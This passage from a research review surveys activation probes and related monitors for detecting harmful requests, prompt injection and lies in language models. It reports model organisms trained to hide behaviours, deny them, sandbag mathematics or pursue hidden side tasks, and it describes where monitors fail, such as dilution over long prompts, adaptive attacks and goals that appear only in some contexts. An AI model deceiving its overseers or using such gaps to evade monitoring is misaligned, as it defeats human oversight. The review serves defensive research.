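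The table shows the errors of six probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to classify the same requests. Only one of the probes was trained on long prompts.

| Monitor | Long harmless, flagged | Long attacks, missed | Multi-turn harmless, flagged | Multi-turn attacks, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
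| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 30.5% |
| Rolling-window attention | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

The first two columns of errors closely match the arithmetic. Mean pooling misses nearly every long attack, while MultiMax misses almost none but flags more harmless prompts. A version of MultiMax with 20 vectors instead of the usual ten flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The rolling window keeps both error rates low.

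Attention pooling also fails on long prompts, because it can make the weights of irrelevant tokens small but not zero. Suppose a trained probe gives one relevant token about 1,100 times the weight of any other. That token receives about half of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only about 0.1% in a prompt of 900,000. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention triggers too often on long prompts, but in their measurements it raised no false alarms and missed most attacks.

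Training on long prompts solved the problem without a new pooling rule, but it was 22 times as expensive as training on short ones. The activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to build a pipeline to load them in pieces. The rolling-window probe got most of the benefit when trained only on short prompts.

Neither remedy did much for multi-turn attacks. The probes with tolerable false-alarm rates still missed a quarter to a third of them, about twice as many as the prompted model missed. Pooling over tokens can find a short passage that looks harmful on its own, but an attack that develops over several turns may not contain one. The team concludes that probes need varied training data as well as a better architecture to transfer broadly. The false-alarm rates for multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the test set probably had only 61 conversations,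 and small differences between these rates mean little. None of the architectures greatly reduced the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises prompts to get past the monitor.

The choice of architecture affected error far more than the random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 such starting points. At the median starting point, the weighted error was 6.4% for the linear mean probe and 2.5% for the best architecture. Picking the best of the 100 on validation data typically lowered the error by only 0.3 percentage points. The leading architectures were statistically indistinguishable. One of them came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from attention pooling, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at taking maxima by itself, although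 the data used to score the designs included long prompts.

The weighted error can also hide missed long attacks, the failure the study was meant to fix. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. In an earlier version that counted false alarms 50 times as heavily, the plain attention probe's weighted error was within 0.1 percentage points of the best probe's, even though it missed 92% of the long attacks.

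### When the whole conversation matters

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found nearly the opposite ranking. The team trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, and tested them on six datasets from other sources. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best. Softmax pooling weights each token by its own score, which gives a result between the mean and the maximum. Reading only the last token consistently did badly. The maximum and the rolling window (40 tokens here) came close to the best methods only on one set of medical texts, where specific words may reveal the stakes.

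Two differences could explain the disagreement with the Gemini study. The conversations were at most about 4,000 tokens long, so dilution mattered less. The stakes of a conversation also usually depend on all of it, whereas a request for malware can fit in a sentence. Kramár and colleagues' results give some support to the first explanation, since attention pooling did slightly better than their maxima on twelve public datasets with no shift between training and testing.

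Even at these lengths, some of the failures look like dilution. The probe gave lower scores to a request for instructions on harassing people when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary. In another prompt, the harm score was high at the word "jammer", but the attention weights were highest at "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes. Unlike taking the maximum, attention pooling can fail by giving almost no weight to a signal the probe has detected.

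On other tasks, the maximum does better even at these lengths. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) is about detecting false statements in long factual answers, where an error can occur anywhere. The maximum beat the mean in all six conditions. On the Mistral-Nemo model, it led by 8.1 AUROC points with answers limited to 256 tokens and by 12.1 points with a limit of 1,024. The prompts and the share of wrong answers also differed between the two settings, so length may not account for the whole increase.

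### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

A monitor that can interrupt a reply has to produce a score after every token, before the reply is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built a probe of this kind to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The labels make this hard to train. Each label covers a complete exchange, but a harmful exchange usually begins with harmless text. Suppose that two exchanges share the same opening and only one goes on to become harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the opening, since half of the exchanges that begin this way carry a harmful label. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at token t by

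w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k/τ)

where z_t is the probe's score before it is turned into a probability, and τ sets how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get little weight, so a low score during the opening costs almost nothing. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty. This suits a system in which one alarm ends the reply.

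The second change guards against isolated spikes. During training, z_t is the average score over the last 16 tokens, so the probe has to find consistent evidence in a run of text. When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces this 16-token average. The probe still raises an alarm if the smoothed score crosses the threshold at any point, so the full rule takes the maximum over short averages, much like the rolling window in the Gemini study.

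The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to break the safeguards, using a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. Removing either change let more attacks through, and removing both let through the most. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer ones did worse. The final probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

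Smoothing doesn't fully prevent alarms on single words. One of the probes that He and colleagues saw raise false alarms on technical terms used this kind of sliding average. Their own method, which used evidence from more of the exchange, didn't flag the harmless examples. These are individual examples, so they don't show how large the advantage is overall.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

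In a cascade, the probe screens all traffic, and a classifier that needs more compute examines only what the probe flags. A false alarm from the probe then uses some extra computation instead of interrupting a user, so the operator can set a low threshold and use a pooling rule as sensitive as the maximum.

The three teams differ in how they choose which cases to pass on. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe decides when its score falls outside them, and Gemini decides when it falls between them. Passing about 8% of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Beyond a certain share, passing on more prompts raised the error, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. The error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings they compared.

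The high-stakes study sends the conversations whose scores lie closest to the median to a second monitor, then averages the two monitors' scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second monitor, checking 40% of the conversations worked as well as checking all of them. The test sets contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases, so the median fell near the boundary between them. High-stakes cases may be rare in real traffic. The median conversation would then be an ordinary harmless one, and the rule would send similar conversations to the second monitor instead of the borderline ones.

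Anthropic's system passes on only exchanges with high scores. For these, it combines the two stages as

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

The combination works partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On the attack exchanges, the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with the classifier's. Anthropic ran the system silently on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the second stage cleared more than 99% of that, leaving 0.05% of the traffic flagged. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the company's earlier classifier on every exchange.

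People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, and no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Attackers had found five serious vulnerabilities in an earlier cascade without a probe, in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 on average, so finding one is only weak evidence that the new system is harder to break. There is stronger evidence that it takes much less compute to run and is no easier to break.

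False alarms are still the reason not to use such probes alone. The best probe in the high-stakes study had a mean AUROC above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 43% of the serious cases, while the best language model caught 55%. The team considers neither method good enough where a false alarm directly affects a user.

### Evidence from several layers

A developer can also combine scores across layers. Anthropic's probe reads the activations of every layer, and it became steadily less effective as the team removed layers. Kramár and colleagues used a single middle layer and didn't compare it with using every layer.

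Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, examined what the extra layers contribute. They used nine chat models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven collections of safe and unsafe prompts. They read only the final token, so they did not pool over tokens. At each layer they computed three scores. The first compares the activation's distances to the average safe and average unsafe prompt, the second compares its distances to the nearest examples of each kind, and the third comes from an ordinary logistic regression. They summarised how each score varies across the layers in 13 numbers and trained a final classifier on the resulting 39.

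Using several layers raised the AUROC only from 0.941, for the best single layer, to 0.955. Recall rose more, by 7.9 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 3% and by 6.4 points at 5%. The Gaussian model predicts most of this gain from a small general improvement in separation, so it need not mean that several layers help particularly with the difficult cases near a strict threshold. In that model, an AUROC of 0.941 corresponds to a d′ of 2.21, and one of 0.955 to a d′ of 2.40. The predicted recall rises from 63% to 70% at a false-positive rate of 3%, and from 71% to 77% at 5%. When AUROC is already high, a small increase can therefore correspond to a difference in recall that matters to an operator.

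Using more layers didn't always help. Feeding each layer's logistic regression score to a final classifier did as well as the 39 numbers, with an AUROC of 0.954. Doing the same with scores along the difference between class averages gave 0.911, worse than one well-chosen layer. The useful information was mainly which side of the boundary the prompt fell on, and in how many layers. How the score changed from one layer to the next added little. But when Sim and Park left the hardest collections out of training, the class averages held up better on them than the fitted boundaries did, so the method that looks best on familiar data isn't necessarily the one to rely on after a change of context.

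### From a score to an alarm policy

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and a monitor that checks each step has dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. The operator bears the cost once per task, when someone has to stop the agent and look. If each check on a harmless task has a false-positive rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k checks is

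1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 5%, this is 23% for five checks, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Real checks on one task are correlated, so the true figure can lie anywhere from p to kp (or 100%, if that is smaller). An operator therefore can't work out the false-positive rate for whole tasks from even a precisely measured rate for single steps.

Correcting for this makes the probe miss more bad steps. To keep false alarms at 5% over ten independent checks, each check can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.51%. For a probe with a d′ of 2, that reduces the chance of catching a single bad step from 64% to about 29%. The AUROC for single steps is 0.92 in both cases.

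In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) measured how much such problems affect real probes. Gao took the highest harmless score from each task or case in a separate calibration set, then chose a threshold that keeps false alarms within the target with 95% confidence. The table shows activation probes' test results for four predictions, with recall and false alarms counted by whole case.

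| What the probe predicts | AUROC | 5% target: recall, false alarms | 10% target: recall, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation is high-stakes | 0.945 | 50%, 1.0% | 65%, 2.0% |
| The model will refuse | 0.934 | 72%, 1.8% | 78%, 8.7% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.803 | 5%, 0% | 53%, 18.7% |
| A web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The planted instructions come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent's tools return text containing an attacker's commands. A Qwen2.5-7B agent attempted each case ten times. The probe read the agent's activations just after the planted text arrived and predicted whether the agent would carry out the command. The table row is for the last token. A version that averaged over all the tokens had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none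 of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. A few harmless attempts with high scores can push the threshold above the scores of nearly all the harmful ones, but they barely change the AUROC because it averages over every pair of harmful and harmless attempts.

At the 10% target, the last-token probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 harmless cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result this bad would have had a probability of about 0.2%. The threshold evidently didn't carry over to the new tasks, although the model and the probe were unchanged. At the 5% target, the main monitors caught attacks only in the benchmark's Slack tasks, so the overall recall is not evidence of protection elsewhere.

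The web agent has no threshold because its calibration set contained only 23 separate harmless tasks, too few to set one. Suppose an operator wants at most 5% of harmless tasks to trigger the alarm and uses the highest of m harmless scores as the threshold. The threshold is too low only if all m scores fall below the level that the top 5% of harmless tasks exceed, which happens with probability 0.95^m. Keeping that probability under 5% requires at least 59 tasks. For the same 5% chance of error, a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29 tasks and a 1% limit requires 299. These must be separate tasks because repeated attempts at one task are not independent. In the first row of the table, 69 harmless examples were just enough for the 5% limit, but the resulting threshold was so high that only 1% of harmless conversations exceeded it, which lowered recall somewhat.

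Gao's agent results need some caution. The AgentDojo test had 38 positive cases, below the minimum of 40 fixed in advance, and it counted ten attempts as one case, which is a stress test that doesn't represent an agent with a single try. The probe also didn't clearly beat a monitor that used only the visible text and another language model's predictions, so part of the difficulty may come from the task itself. Adding activations to a text-based monitor did improve recall at the 5% target by 26 percentage points for high-stakes conversations and 11 for refusals.

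The probe with the highest AUROC may not be the best one at the threshold a developer uses. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank cases well only in the region where fewer than 10% of harmless cases raise an alarm. This lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for 10% false alarms, it raised recall from 78% to 81% and lowered the actual false-positive rate from 8.7% to 6.7%. The same approach failed at a 5% target, where recall fell from 72% to 57%.

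## Asking the model a question so that the signal forms at a known token

Pooling rules search a text for the tokens that carry a signal. A monitor can instead add a question after the text, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and read the activations at the answer. If it does this on a copy of the conversation, the user never sees the question. The answer is one word at a known position, and whether it is true depends on what the model said earlier. A probe trained on such answers reads the same kind of token whether the model has just answered a quiz or spent an hour working as an agent on a server.

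Li and colleagues found that a task's transferable representation forms mainly at the colon before an answer. A question about honesty may likewise make the model gather the evidence at the token where it has to answer. This is an inference that neither Cooney and colleagues nor Hollinsworth and colleagues tested in their experiments with follow-up questions. The method could also work for the simpler reason that the probe's inputs vary less when the training and test texts all end in the same words.

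### Comparing the two possible answers

The model doesn't have to answer the question itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues prefill the answer, once as "Yes." and once as "No.", and run the probe on both versions. After a lie, "Yes" to "Did you respond truthfully?" is a second lie and "No" is a confession. After an honest reply, "Yes" is true and "No" is false. If s is the probe's score for falsehood, the contrast score is

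contrast = s(Yes) − s(No).

For a question like "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", the lie is "No", so the order of subtraction is reversed.

The contrast removes any offset that the conversation adds to both versions. In these invented scores, a conversation about secrets raises every score by 3.

| Conversation | s(Yes) | s(No) | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, honest reply | −1 | 1 | −2 |
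| Ordinary, lie | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| About secrets, honest reply | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| About secrets, lie | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0, a probe that read only the "Yes" version would flag the honest reply about secrets, but the contrast classifies all four replies correctly.

The cancellation is exact only for raw scores. For their simpler probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues compress each score to between 0 and 1 before subtracting. The lie in the ordinary conversation then has a contrast of 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, and the lie about secrets has 0.98 − 0.88 = 0.10. The sign is still right, but a threshold of 0.2 would miss the second lie.

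The contrast can also improve the ranking. In the Gaussian model, suppose a lie raises s(Yes) by 2σ and lowers s(No) by 2σ, so that the contrast moves by 4σ. If the noise in the two scores has correlation ρ, then

d′ = 4 / √(2(1 − ρ)).

With independent noise, d′ is 2.8 and the AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.98. If the noise is shared, the AUROC rises further because the subtraction removes the shared part. But if the "No" version carries no signal, the contrast moves by only 2σ. With independent noise, the AUROC then drops to 0.84 because subtracting the "No" score only adds noise.

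In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on false answers about topics that are politically sensitive in China, combining the question with the contrast helped every probe on the larger Qwen3.5 models.

### A probe trained on "Did you lie?"

Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on the activation at the model's own yes or no to the question "Did you lie in the last message?" The question came after the model had answered which country a famous city is in. System prompts told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stick to the lie. A "no" could follow either an honest answer or a lie, so the word alone didn't determine the label.

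They compared this Did-You-Lie probe with three other detectors. The first was the instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second asked the tested model 50 unrelated yes/no questions after its reply and classified the reply by the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", without using activations. The third was a separate language model that read the whole transcript, including the tested model's written reasoning, and judged whether the tested model had lied.

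The first test used about 5,000 trivia answers from each model, under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain its lie if challenged. Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies the detector flags and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag. A detector that is no better than chance scores 0.5.

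Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The Did-You-Lie probe followed this trend least closely. It scored 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B but only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model tested. On Gemma 4 31B it scored 0.68, while the instruction-pair probe scored 0.95. Its median was 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the instruction-pair probe, so asking the question gave no overall advantage on lies that came from a prompt.

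### Lies that come from training

When a prompt tells a model to lie, the instructions stay in the context. To test lies without such instructions, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven hidden behaviours. Some assume the user is a woman, or assume the user is a man, without saying so. Others invent citations about AI safety, or deliberately fail mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. The models all deny their behaviour when asked.

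The denial is a lie only if the model believes it has the behaviour, and a fine-tuned model might have learned to produce the words without believing it does. The researchers therefore trained the models to reason about the behaviour in writing before answering, and discarded test replies whose reasoning didn't clearly show this belief. For example, one model reasons that it knows the user is female but should deny it, then tells the user it has no information about their gender.

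Written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind an answer, especially when researchers have trained the model to write it. The team's second check used tasks outside the training data in which the model is never asked about the belief. For example, to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model must choose between a masculine and a feminine participle. The gender models used the learned gender in 60% of such cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The mathematics models reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of new problems. An earlier model that researchers had trained to assume a female user still assumed a male one 23% of the time.

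The table compares the detectors' median results on prompted lies and on the lies of these model organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes ranked the trained lies equally well, so the Did-You-Lie probe's higher accuracy seems to come from its threshold, which the team set on Alpaca replies followed by the same question. The threshold may have transferred better because the question made calibration and test scores come from the same kind of token.

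The judge that reads the reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but the selection of lies favoured it, since every one had visible evidence in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity that affects any such test. Researchers need some way to detect a model's belief to prove that it is lying, so they can only test detectors on lies that some method can already detect.

To find out whether the training or the type of secret caused the failures, they gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B a system prompt that told it to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe still did badly, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90. This probe can evidently detect this kind of secret when the prompt supplies it, but does worse when the secret has been trained into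 the weights. The comparison covers only the gender secret, so it may not explain the failures on the other behaviours.

A larger probe trained on much more varied data recovered much of the loss. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested it on the seven organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B and obtained a median AUROC of 0.94 against honest answers to control questions. They applied the probe directly to the denial, without a follow-up question, but the context included the model's reasoning, which mentions its hidden goal. When they removed the reasoning and added "Did you respond truthfully?", the median was 0.91, though that test used a slightly different set of organisms and honest answers. A follow-up question is therefore one way to detect the signal, but a strong enough probe may not need it.

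### How much the wording matters

Cooney and colleagues also trained probes on two other questions, "Were you being honest with that response?" and "Was the answer you just gave truthful?" Each had a median balanced accuracy of 0.79, against 0.82 for "Did you lie?" The differences between questions were larger on individual models. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the question about lying scored 0.87 and the one about honesty 0.73, while on Gemma 2 9B, the question about truthfulness scored 0.79 and the one about lying 0.70.

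Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the probe stays the same and only the question changes. They used SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent does a user's task while secretly pursuing a harmful side task, and asked one of three questions after each step:

- "Did you take any actions misaligned to the user's intent?"
- "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"
- "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?"

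On Qwen3.5-2B, the choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33. On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, it changed by at most 0.06. Size isn't the only factor, because AUROC still changed by up to 0.12 on Nemotron-3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters.

The question about a hidden side task gave the highest AUROC for 29 of 36 combinations of model and probe. Its advantage was larger on BashArena, a benchmark with long system-administration tasks, where its AUROC was up to 0.12 higher than the second question's. An honest administrator often does things that nobody explicitly requested, such as editing a firewall's whitelist, so the second question can raise false alarms there. But the side-task question is more specific, so the operator has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

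### Who answers the question

A follow-up question changes the model's context, partly because the chat templates of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 delete the model's earlier reasoning by default when a new user message arrives. The model then answers a question about its honesty without access to the reasoning in which it may have planned the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the reasoning for Nemotron-3 and got mixed results. On SHADE-Arena, keeping it lowered AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 on the smallest model and changed it by less than 0.02 on the largest. On multiple-choice questions where a hint had led the model to abandon its own answer, keeping the reasoning raised the AUROC of every probe. Some of that gain may come from the text itself, since the hint appeared in the reasoning more often in the deceptive cases.

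A more serious objection is that the question addresses whichever character the model is playing. Von Klinski and colleagues' version of the "Did you lie?" probe fell to an AUROC of 0.328 when true and false replies both followed a character's prompt, which fits this concern.

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model organism that isolates the problem. The model steers questions about graphics processors towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, but behaves like the original model when the prompt describes a free customer. It recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 replies to enterprise customers and in none of 159 to free ones, and it denied having the goal to both groups. The probe separated the enterprise denials from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. For free customers the AUROC was 0.745, and at a threshold that caught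 94% of the enterprise lies, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials to free customers.

The probe is right both times by the team's definition, because the character that serves free customers has no hidden goal to lie about. But an auditor who asked only as a free customer would conclude that the model was safe. The question shows what the model represents in the current context, and a harmful goal may appear only in a context that the auditor hasn't created.

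Including an example of the behaviour in the conversation can make false denials easier for a probe to detect. On the organism that fails mathematics questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.63 when the conversation contained only the question about its goal, and 0.93 when the previous turn showed the model answering a mathematics problem wrongly. The AUROC rose on all eight organisms. Hollinsworth and colleagues added the example to make the model believe that it has the goal, and they conclude that their probes can detect false denials on every organism in at least some settings. But the wrong answer is also visible in the text, so the probe may be detecting a contradiction between the denial and the conversation, which is easier than detecting a hidden belief.

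Some models also answer questions about themselves unreliably. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it had not been trained to have, and 17.5 to 20% of its answers were false confessions. The rate for two Qwen models was at most 2.5%. A probe applied to the answers of a model like Llama may be detecting a mistaken self-description.

### Recovering who has which property

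Asking whether the model lied gives only a yes or no. Another approach is to read out the model's representation of the situation and compare it with the model's output. A list of concepts isn't enough for this, because "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." contains the same names and jobs as the version with the jobs swapped. Similarly, the two requests about a tracker in a car shared their vocabulary.

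Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, addressed this by building statements from parts. One set of probes finds names and jobs at individual tokens. A second step matches them using a binding subspace, which is a small set of directions. If the context says that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the activations for "Greg" and "nurse" are similar in this subspace, but those for "Greg" and "physicist" are not. In a made-up example with two directions, suppose Greg is at (1, 0), Laura at (0, 1), nurse at (0.9, 0.1) and physicist at (0.2, 0.8). Greg's dot product is 0.9 with nurse and 0.2 with physicist, so the output is WorksAs(Greg, nurse). Laura's is 0.8 with physicist and 0.1 with nurse, so she is matched with physicist.

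Earlier work, described in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), used probes to determine whether a whole proposition, such as that a chest contains a key, was true in a small imagined world. Those probes did not use the proposition's structure. Feng and colleagues instead combine parts, so they can read out a pairing of a name and a job without a separate probe for that pair.

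Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple English templates, and the probes still worked when they rewrote the same information as short stories or translated it into Spanish. They also tested three situations in which a model's answers misrepresent its input: instructions planted in the text, a backdoor (a hidden trigger trained into the model) and gender bias. In all three, the propositions from the probes still matched the input, so the model had correctly represented who did which job even though its answers didn't reflect this.

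These results are encouraging about changes in wording and language, but according to the 2024 version, the tests used a closed world with a fixed list of relations and properties. A monitor would need to know in advance which names, properties and relations matter, which is unrealistic when the agent it monitors has access to a company's files.

### Models that answer questions about activations

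An activation oracle needs no fixed list, because it is itself a language model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four models to take activations as input along with an ordinary question, such as "Is this statement true?" The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After an early layer, the oracle adds the activation v to its own activation h at the placeholder:

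h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction. Changes in an activation's length, which can shift a linear probe's scores, therefore can't affect the oracle's answers, though the oracle also loses any information the length contained.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about system prompts, answering yes/no questions about texts, and predicting the words just before or after the tokens the activations came from. All the training activations came from the original models. The main tests used fine-tuned versions with secrets that never appeared in plain words in the text, so both the models and the task were new to the oracles.

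In one test, models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In a second test, the model followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal, and the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, against 52%. Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracle got about 14% of the facts right on the open models, compared with 5% for a version without oracle training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5.

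Oracles transfer beyond their training data, but they are often wrong. They also answer when they have little evidence, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released Qwen3 oracles on new safety tasks and found their answers vague, or confidently false when asked for details. Many apparent successes came from what the paper calls text inversion, where the oracle reconstructs the words near the activation and paraphrases them. An oracle can also work out an answer from general knowledge. The test with fictional people rules out both shortcuts, and the open models' accuracy on it was low.

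Choi and colleagues at Transluce trained larger oracles in 2026. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared an early version of these with a probe on their model organisms. They appended "Did you respond truthfully?" to each denial, prefilled "Yes.", and asked the oracle whether the assistant had responded truthfully. The probe used the contrast score on the same question. They also tested self-report, which used no activations and compared the organism's own probabilities for "No" and "Yes". The table gives each method's AUROC for separating false denials from honest ones.

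| Hidden behaviour | Oracle | Probe | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Avoids helping with harm to animals | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
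| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Fails mathematics questions in English | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The most surprising result is in the self-report column, where the median of 0.91 equals the probe's. On these organisms, then, asking the question accounted for much of the probe's performance, and the probe added little to what the model's own probabilities already contained. The probe added more on the politically sensitive topics, where self-report scored 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen3.5 models and every probe scored at least 0.98 on those with 9 billion parameters or more.

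None of the three methods reliably flags hidden goals. At a threshold that flags no more than 2% of honest denials, the median recall was 43% for the oracle, 40% for the probe and 39% for self-report. On five of the eight organisms, the oracle typically scored even lies as more likely truthful than not, so it could rank them as more suspect than honest denials but couldn't identify them as lies. The comparison also favored the oracle, which read all 64 layers at every token, while the probe read six layers of the final exchange. The oracle takes far more compute to run, and Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that it may not be immune to collusion, as a simple probe is, because it shares so much with the model it examines.

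## Broader training data, selected subspaces and larger probes

Even when training and test texts end with the same follow-up question, the conversations before it can still differ, including in the kind of deception they contain. A probe trained on one kind of deception may miss others even when the activations contain the information needed to detect them.

### Probes for particular kinds of deception

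*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* measured how much a single deception probe can cover. The team trained instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on ten sets of the model's own replies. The sets came from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tests and from Liars' Bench, a large benchmark for lie detectors (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025). Liars' Bench has six scenarios, and its lies include omissions, misrepresentations and answers that evade a question with irrelevant truths. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that detector performance varies with the setting and the type of lie.

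With the original instructions to be honest or deceptive, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. Probes trained on the test sets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the information but the original probe failed to detect it.

The team then had a language model write 16 new pairs of instructions, each about one kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The table compares the original probe with the best of these targeted probes on five of the test sets. MASK is a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else.

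| Test set | Original instructions | Best targeted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Persuasion game with instructed lies | 0.984 | 0.985 |

Picking the best targeted probe for each set raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because it relies on the test labels to pick the probes. The best single probe for all the sets, chosen on separate validation examples, reached only 0.721. The probe that did best on one half of a set also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. This suggests the best choice is fairly stable, but an operator needs labelled examples of the right kind to find it.

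Knowing only the kind of deception helps less. The team generated test replies for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe ranked in the top three for eight kinds and beat the original probe for twelve. Many of the probes also gave nearly the same scores. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, false alarms, tricks and white lies all correlated with one another at 0.84 or above, so these six instructions seem to produce roughly the same direction.

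On known facts in MASK, the original probe scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who is asked whether the company knew of software problems in its aircraft, and it answers truthfully. The original probe flags this answer, while the probe for overt lies does not. The team suggests that the original probe may score the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues also found that this kind of probe confuses honesty with obedience.

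Training on more varied facts helps little, since the choice of facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in performance. A test that changes only the topic is also too easy. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography in a small Qwen model. The probe perfectly separated lies from truths about science and history. But every lie followed the same role-play prompt, and every honest answer followed a short direct question. Nyoma points out that the probe may therefore have learned to detect the prompt.

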